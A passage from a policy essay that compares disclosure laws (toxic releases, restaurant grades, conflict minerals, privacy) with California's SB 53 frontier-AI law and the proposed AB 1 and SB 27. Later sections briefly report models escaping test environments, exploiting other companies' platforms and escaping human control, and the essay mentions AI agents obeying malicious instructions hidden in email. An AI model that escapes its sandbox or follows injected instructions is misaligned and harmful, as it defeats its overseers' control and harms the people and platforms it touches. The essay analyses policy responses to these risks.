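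Bui studied oil refineries, which became much cleaner. Much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary regulation, because refineries that spent more on controlling other air pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals. Earlier researchers had found that share prices fell when the inventory exposed heavy polluters. Bui pointed out that every company's figures came out on the same day, so those researchers had treated price movements as more independent than they were. After she corrected for this, the effect on oil companies' share prices was no longer statistically significant.

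She concluded that disclosure most probably worked through state and local governments, which used the data to regulate toxic chemicals more strictly. Her evidence covers one industry, and nobody measured toxic releases before 1987, so the size of the effect is unknown. But Fung and colleagues also found that officials responded more than homebuyers or job seekers did. Federal regulators had wanted stricter rules for years but lacked the data to justify them.

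Bennear's finding is a reason for caution when counting reports under the AI laws in later years. If developers train more of their models with fewer than 10^26 operations, they will publish fewer reports on risky models, and the drop could be mistaken for progress.

### Restaurant grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B or C to display in the window. The grade was simple, and customers could see it just before they walked in. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that restaurants became cleaner, customers favoured those with better grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%.

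They had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California. To allow for general changes in hospital use, they also looked at digestive illnesses that don't come from food. The logic of the comparison is:

effect of grades = (change in food poisoning in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in hospital admissions in 61% of the debates it identified. Ho and his co-authors had believed the result themselves. They spent three years working on food safety, including designing a grading system for the Seattle area, before they re-examined the data.

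The original study covered 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues used data going back to 1983 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading started. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading rules, they found almost the same apparent effect.

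They also found that the original statistical model left out a term needed for the comparison above. They added it, along with campylobacter, a very common cause of food poisoning that the first study had excluded. Mandatory grades appeared to cut admissions by about 26% in 1995–1999 when the term was missing, but including it reduced the estimate to about 10%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

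Jin and Leslie (2019), in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stand by their original conclusion. They still find a clear decline in admissions compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest the grades may also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. That is possible if chains cleaned up all their kitchens, but it can't explain why admissions started falling years before the first grade appeared. The 20% figure is therefore not good evidence that disclosure protects health.

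Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on customers and cleanliness, but other research supports the claim that diners respond to hygiene scores. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to show the scores online. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

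However, a better score doesn't always mean a cleaner kitchen. The Transparency Policy Project cites Ho's earlier findings that grades in San Diego became inflated and that inspectors in New York scored restaurants inconsistently.

### Conflict minerals

In 2010 Congress passed a disclosure law meant to weaken armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that were making money from tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold. The law requires companies that use these minerals to investigate where they came from and file a yearly report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One of its sponsors hoped that consumers and investors would use the reports to make better decisions.

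*Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern Congo. Violence had instead spread around small gold mines, perhaps because gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other minerals. The SEC disputed some of the findings, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change them.

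Companies got better at tracking their supplies. But an estimated 62% of those that carried out a full investigation for their 2023 reports said they could not determine where their minerals came from. A phone buyer who wanted to avoid funding a militia could read such a report from every manufacturer and still not know which phone to choose.

### Why mortgage data worked

The mortgage law is the most useful model for AI because it didn't depend on ordinary consumers. Since 1975 American banks have had to disclose information about their home loans, which now includes the borrower's race, sex and income and the home's neighbourhood. Few people compare these data before applying for a mortgage, but regulators consider them when a bank asks to merge with another, and community groups can use them to build a public case against a bank. Fung and colleagues cite research showing that banks tended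 to improve their lending before applying to merge.

These cases suggest four conditions for success, which the table applies to SB 53 as well.

| | Comparable measure | Reader with power | Decision that uses it | Way to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage data | Loans by race, income and area | Bank regulators | Approving a merger | Lend more fairly |
| Restaurant grades | One letter | Diners | Where to eat | Clean the kitchen |
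| Toxic releases | Pounds, which ignore how toxic a chemical is | State and local governments | Setting pollution rules | Use or release less |
| Conflict minerals | Often missing, because the source is unknown | Consumers and investors, with little information to act on | Buying a product or share | Change suppliers, if the source can be traced |
| SB 53 documents | None; each developer chooses its own tests | Attorney General, if a developer breaks the law | No official decision before release | Test more, add safeguards or delay |

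SB 53 does well only in the last column. Developers know how to reduce some risks, but the law doesn't give them a common measure or tie their reports to an approval they need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expected transparency to inform consumers, the public and future policymakers. None of these groups regularly makes a decision that matters to a developer the way merger approval matters to a bank, though other readers might.

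### Investors and insurers

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so American securities law, which is much older than SB 53, now requires it to tell investors about the main risks to its business. Buyers can sue over a materially false statement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Reading it at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours. In it, the company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

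An investor can't do much with that warning, because human extinction would make every other share worthless too. A company can also protect itself from lawsuits by listing all the risks it can think of, whether or not it considers them likely.

An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* suggests looking at more ordinary matters, such as safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. Failures in these areas could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation or a loss of business customers, all of which affect the share price. Model reports and frameworks cover some of these matters, but they don't have to list safety incidents, which companies report confidentially to the state under SB 53.

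Investors have only a limited interest in preventing a catastrophe. Someone with $10,000 in shares can lose at most $10,000, even if the company causes $10 billion in damage to other people. Investors may also have little say in how the company is run. *Fortune* reported in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk..." (October 2026) that Anthropic's structure gives public shareholders almost no control, so an unhappy shareholder can sell but probably can't change the policy. The filing shows that investors receive information about safety, but not that they act on it. Share prices have fallen only slightly and briefly after privacy breaches, which gives little reason to expect a strong reaction.

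An insurer has to decide whether to cover a company, at what price and on what conditions, so in principle it has good reason to read the company's disclosures carefully. Suppose Halden, the invented developer from earlier, wants $100 million of cover. If the chance of a claim for the full amount is 1 in 1,000 a year, the insurer needs $100,000 in annual premiums to break even, before its own costs. If the chance is 1 in 100, it needs $1 million. Halden could save $900,000 a year by proving that its risk is the lower of the two.

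The insurer can't tell from a safety framework which group that is. The framework describes procedures, but the insurer needs to know how often things go wrong and how much that costs. Incident reports would help, but the insurer can see them only if Halden agrees to share them. The insurer could demand this before offering a policy.

So far, the clearest sign of action is that some insurers want to stop covering the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An exclusion applied to all companies gives them no reason to be safer. Insurers also pay only up to the policy's limit, so Halden's premium would not reflect damage above $100 million.

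### Business customers, governments and rivals

Business customers decide which model to buy and how much access to give it. A bank that wants an AI agent to handle payments needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes or obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email. Some model reports include tests for these problems, but SB 53 doesn't require them. A large customer can ask for the results in its contract, but a small one usually has to accept what the developer publishes.

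Chemical warnings give some grounds for optimism. Since 1983 American manufacturers have had to describe the hazards of their chemicals to the businesses that buy them, which must pass the information on to workers. Fung and colleagues cite research in which workers understood only about 60% of the information and seldom used it. But 30% of employers in one survey had switched to safer chemicals, possibly because they feared lawsuits. Business customers may likewise respond to AI disclosures when they could be liable for the harm, but they have less reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect strangers.

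Governments could set conditions on their own purchases, as they do on merger approvals. For example, California could refuse to buy a model unless outsiders had tested it for catastrophic risks and the state had seen the results. A developer that lost a $20 million contract would lose as much in revenue as it would pay in 20 maximum fines under SB 53. This wouldn't require a new regulator, because officials already have to choose a supplier.

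But a government may want something other than safety. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026). This is strong evidence that a government buyer can respond to a developer's stated limits, in this case by punishing the developer for having them.

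A company's rivals are probably the best-qualified readers of its disclosures. Their staff understand the tests, can run some of them on a competitor's public model, and have a commercial reason to expose a false claim. They can also easily copy good ideas from a published framework. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by the following May. The timing doesn't prove imitation, since governments were also pressing for such documents.

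Rivals can copy weak promises as easily as strong ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their safeguards depend on what others do. A developer that reads about a competitor's lower standard may treat it as permission to lower its own. Rivals therefore respond to disclosures quickly, but not necessarily in the way the legislature intended.

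### Writing without readers

Some people argue that writing a disclosure improves a company even if nobody reads it, because someone has to collect the facts, and managers may not like what they learn. Some banks, for example, traced their data flows for the first time to write privacy notices. Fung and colleagues add that a safety or environmental officer can use a coming disclosure to win support for changes that coworkers had resisted.

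They also found that companies often act early. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out, and food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. But these companies acted because they expected people to read the disclosures. If managers learned that nobody did, the effect would probably fade.

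Conflict minerals reports are a better test of whether writing a disclosure changes what a company does, because few buyers could use them. Having to write the reports led companies to track their supplies more carefully, but most still couldn't tell where their minerals came from, and the Congo didn't become safer as a result. Requiring a company to write a report seems to help most when it can find the answer without much expense and would want to act on it anyway.

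Some AI risks fit that description. If Halden's staff discovered while drafting a model report that nobody had tested the final version, they could test it before release, and Halden would benefit from avoiding an embarrassing failure. A finding that the model needed six more months of work would be much harder to act on, because Halden would pay for the delay and most of the people protected by the delay would never know about it.

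## Whether disclosure rules delay stronger rules or prepare them

A disclosure law can also delay stronger rules, because companies can ask legislators to wait and see whether it works, and legislators can tell voters that they have acted. But disclosures can expose a problem and give officials a basis for stronger rules. American privacy law provides evidence of both effects.

### After the FTC asked for a law

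Critics of notice and choice say that for decades it took the place of real limits on data use. In 1999 the FTC told Congress that an online privacy law wasn't yet appropriate, because the industry was making progress. The main sign of progress was that more websites had posted something about privacy, however brief, so the spread of notices became a reason not to regulate conduct.

The FTC changed its position in 2000 and asked for a law. But in October 2001 its new chairman, Timothy Muris, said that it was too soon for general privacy legislation and that the agency would spend more on enforcing existing law. A Senate committee approved an online privacy bill in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it. The FTC called for general legislation again in 2012. In 2022, a House committee approved a broad privacy bill 53 to 2, but it never reached a floor vote either.

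Self-regulation made the delay easier to defend. Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, found in *Many Failures* (2011) that industry privacy programmes tended to appear when the government threatened to act and to fade once the threat passed. For example, a group of companies that sold information for locating people announced privacy principles in 1997 and disbanded in 2001.

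This history doesn't prove that Congress would have acted if websites had posted no notices. Companies would still have lobbied against a law. The 2022 bill also faced a separate objection from Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that it offered less protection than the law of her own state, California, which it would largely have overridden.

### How disclosures helped later laws

Defenders of disclosure can point out that privacy policies gave the FTC promises to enforce, as in its cases against Snapchat and Facebook. Letters notifying people of data breaches had a more direct effect on legislation. When criminals obtained data from the broker ChoicePoint, the company at first wrote only to about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. Officials elsewhere demanded letters for their own residents, and the scandal led most states to pass breach laws within a few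 years, although these were mostly disclosure laws too.

Limits on the use of data took much longer. California passed a general privacy law in June 2018, about three months after the Cambridge Analytica story became international news, and the law's findings mention the scandal. The law let people see and delete their data and stop companies from selling it. In 2020 voters added a rule that companies may collect and use only what is reasonably necessary for their purpose. A 2024 Maryland law goes further and bans the sale of sensitive data.

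Journalists and a former employee, not Facebook's privacy policy, exposed Cambridge Analytica, and the scandal changed the law. But Facebook's earlier promises, and the settlement that followed from them, allowed the FTC to seek a $5 billion penalty under existing law. The claims that disclosure rules delay stronger rules and that they prepare them are therefore both partly right. Voters approved California's limit on data use 20 years after the FTC's request, and by then tracking funded much of the internet.

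### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required leading AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to maintain the ability to shut down their models. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the dangers the bill was meant to address were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

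SB 53 was a compromise, and audits were part of the bargaining. Lawmakers added an audit duty to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar duty after fierce opposition. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to technology industry lobbying.

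But SB 53 can't have caused the defeat of SB 1047, because the veto came first. In privacy, companies had already posted their notices when the FTC asked for a stronger law, so opponents could argue that the notices were enough. In AI, the stronger bill failed first, and legislators then passed the weaker rules they could get enacted. SB 53 didn't prevent stronger laws elsewhere either. Illinois copied its template in 2026 and also required audits.

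Critics still think California lost time. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "very roughly" two years. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack on Hugging Face. SB 1047 defined an incident more broadly than SB 53 does, and its definition was much like the one New York's legislature first passed. But OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack showed an increased risk.

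Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say more should follow. They want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

For a while, it seemed optimistic to expect disclosure rules to lead to stronger ones. CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, laws that resembled what companies already did had passed, and the idea of a "kill switch" had lost support. Three months later, Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November he recommended that the state have the power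 to shut down dangerous models in an emergency.

### AB 1 and SB 27

California lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Of these, AB 1 and SB 27 bear most directly on SB 53.

AB 1 would amend SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises the main changes:

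- The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large developers.
- Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it.
- They would have to report incidents like those of summer 2026 within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a developer disclose information about it.

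AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills. This change would cover many of the models that SB 53 misses. AB 1 would define large developers by their spending on frontier AI research and development, with a threshold of $100 million a year. A start-up with billions from investors but almost no sales would count as large under AB 1, though not under SB 53.

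SB 27 would regulate the pace of AI research. White explains in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that developers would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and other work. Independent evaluators would check the reports. The emergency office could then limit how much computing power a company used to improve its AI, delay the internal use of models that automate research, or require that a minimum share of computing power go to reducing risk. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). The bill targets the five fastest-moving developers, and the office would adjust the limits every three months (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*,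 2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | AB 1 (proposed) | SB 27 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Yearly audit | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers | Evaluators verify monthly reports |
| Stopping a model | Developer must be able to shut it down | No power | No power | State emergency orders | State can limit or delay use |
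| Limits on research | None | None | None | Risk assessment before internal use | Limits on computing power |

Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring both bills. Mowshowitz lists individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the supporters, though their employers may not have taken the same position. He endorses both bills, but says he would not have endorsed something like SB 27 a year earlier because he would have worried too much that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

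One objection is that strict rules help the biggest companies by keeping out competitors. Mowshowitz answers that the main restrictions would apply only to frontier companies and so put them at a disadvantage. This answer works well for SB 27, which is aimed at five developers, but less well for AB 1, because a company that grows past $100 million in research spending would take on new costs.

Evaluators who work inside a company could also become too sympathetic to it. American regulators already place examiners inside the largest banks. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, David Beim found that its supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. Rotating evaluators between developers would reduce this risk, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

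An OpenAI employee known online as Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about SB 27's caps on the share of computing power used for research. Suppose Halden, the invented developer from earlier, has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 of them for research. A 40% cap would force it to cut that number to 40,000. But if Halden then doubled its total to 200,000 chips, the same cap would allow 80,000 for research. It could also relabel some research as customer service. SB 27 appears to let the state set absolute limits too, which would prevent Halden from expanding its research by adding chips, but not from relabeling it.

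Other proposals go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, and Focal News mentions criminal liability for developers whose models escape human control.

### National proposals

Stronger state laws would achieve little if Congress overrode them, which is called pre-emption. Its effect depends on whether the federal law sets a floor, which states can exceed, or a ceiling, which they can't. Suppose Congress copied SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and California then passed AB 1, which sets a 24-hour deadline. Developers would have to report within 24 hours if the federal law were a floor, but could take 15 days if it were a ceiling.

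President Trump's administration wants federal law to limit how strictly states can regulate AI. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, Trump issued an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state rules. CSIS notes that the release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April made the administration more concerned about safety, but an order in June only set up a voluntary programme for giving the government early access to models.

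OpenAI has proposed making the state laws a national standard. This would extend the duties in SB 53 to developers that California might struggle to reach, but it would hold back stronger rules if states could no longer add to those duties.

Anthropic's proposal was more detailed. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

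The draft went beyond disclosure, whereas SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model, even through a court. The draft would have improved on the law California had in October. Depending on the wording that Anthropic promised to change, it might also have prevented the law California proposed in December, which would let the emergency office issue orders itself.

There are good reasons to want a national law. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better. Companies also prefer to follow one set of rules. So far the state laws are similar enough that following all of them shouldn't cost much more than following one, though AB 1 would widen the differences. States can reduce duplication without giving up their own rules. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept compliance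 with a federal reporting rule that is about as strict as the state's. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling" (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

### Clauses that help a law grow

Privacy law shows how much a pre-emption clause can matter. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which required banks to send privacy notices, allowed states to give customers more protection. In 2003 California required financial companies to get consent before sharing most customer information with outside companies. The California law also limited sharing between companies under common ownership, but a federal credit-reporting law barred states from going further than federal rules on that kind of sharing. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that the credit-reporting law blocked part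 of California's limit.

Regulators can also strengthen a law if they have the power to update its definitions. The children's online privacy law of 1998 let the FTC write rules, and in 2013 the agency extended "personal information" to include photos, location and the identifiers used to track a device across websites, without a new vote in Congress. New York's AI office has a similar power to add reporting and publication duties, but California's officials can only recommend a new computing threshold.

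A review date is more useful if the law changes automatically when legislators don't act. California's 2018 privacy law temporarily excluded most information about employees. The legislature failed to extend the exclusion, so employees gained full rights in January 2023 without a new law. SB 53's yearly review triggers no automatic change. The legislature could instead have the threshold drop on a fixed date unless it voted to keep the existing figure.

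Reports to the legislature are the weakest of these tools because they don't oblige anyone to fix the problems they describe. The FTC reported to Congress on online privacy in 1998, 1999 and 2000, but Congress didn't pass the general law the FTC asked for. A clause requiring legislators to hold a hearing and vote on a report's recommendations would put more pressure on them.

### What changed lawmakers' minds in 2026

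SB 53's defenders expected its disclosures to provide evidence for the next law, but most of the public evidence came from other sources. Legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 before the emergency office had to publish its first summary of incident reports, which isn't due until 2027. Bauer-Kahan writes that much of what the public knows about models escaping control comes from companies' voluntary reports. California's governor cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms when he announced the November recommendations.

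Confidential reports may also have helped. The state agency that wrote the recommendations consulted the emergency office that receives these reports, but outsiders can't tell whether the reports influenced the advice.

SB 53 can be seen as a substitute for stronger law, since California waited for an attack before returning to ideas it had rejected in 2024. Others can argue that the law was preparation and that legislators could respond within months because they already had a law to amend and an office to enforce it. The attack also showed that SB 53 defines an incident too narrowly, which AB 1 would fix.

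The incidents probably mattered more than any disclosure duty, but they don't explain everything, because Congress learned about the same attacks and had passed no binding law on frontier AI by early December. California already had definitions, responsible officials and legislators who had worked on the subject for more than two years. But its governor was also willing to change his position, while the president opposed strict rules, so the comparison can't show how much SB 53 contributed.
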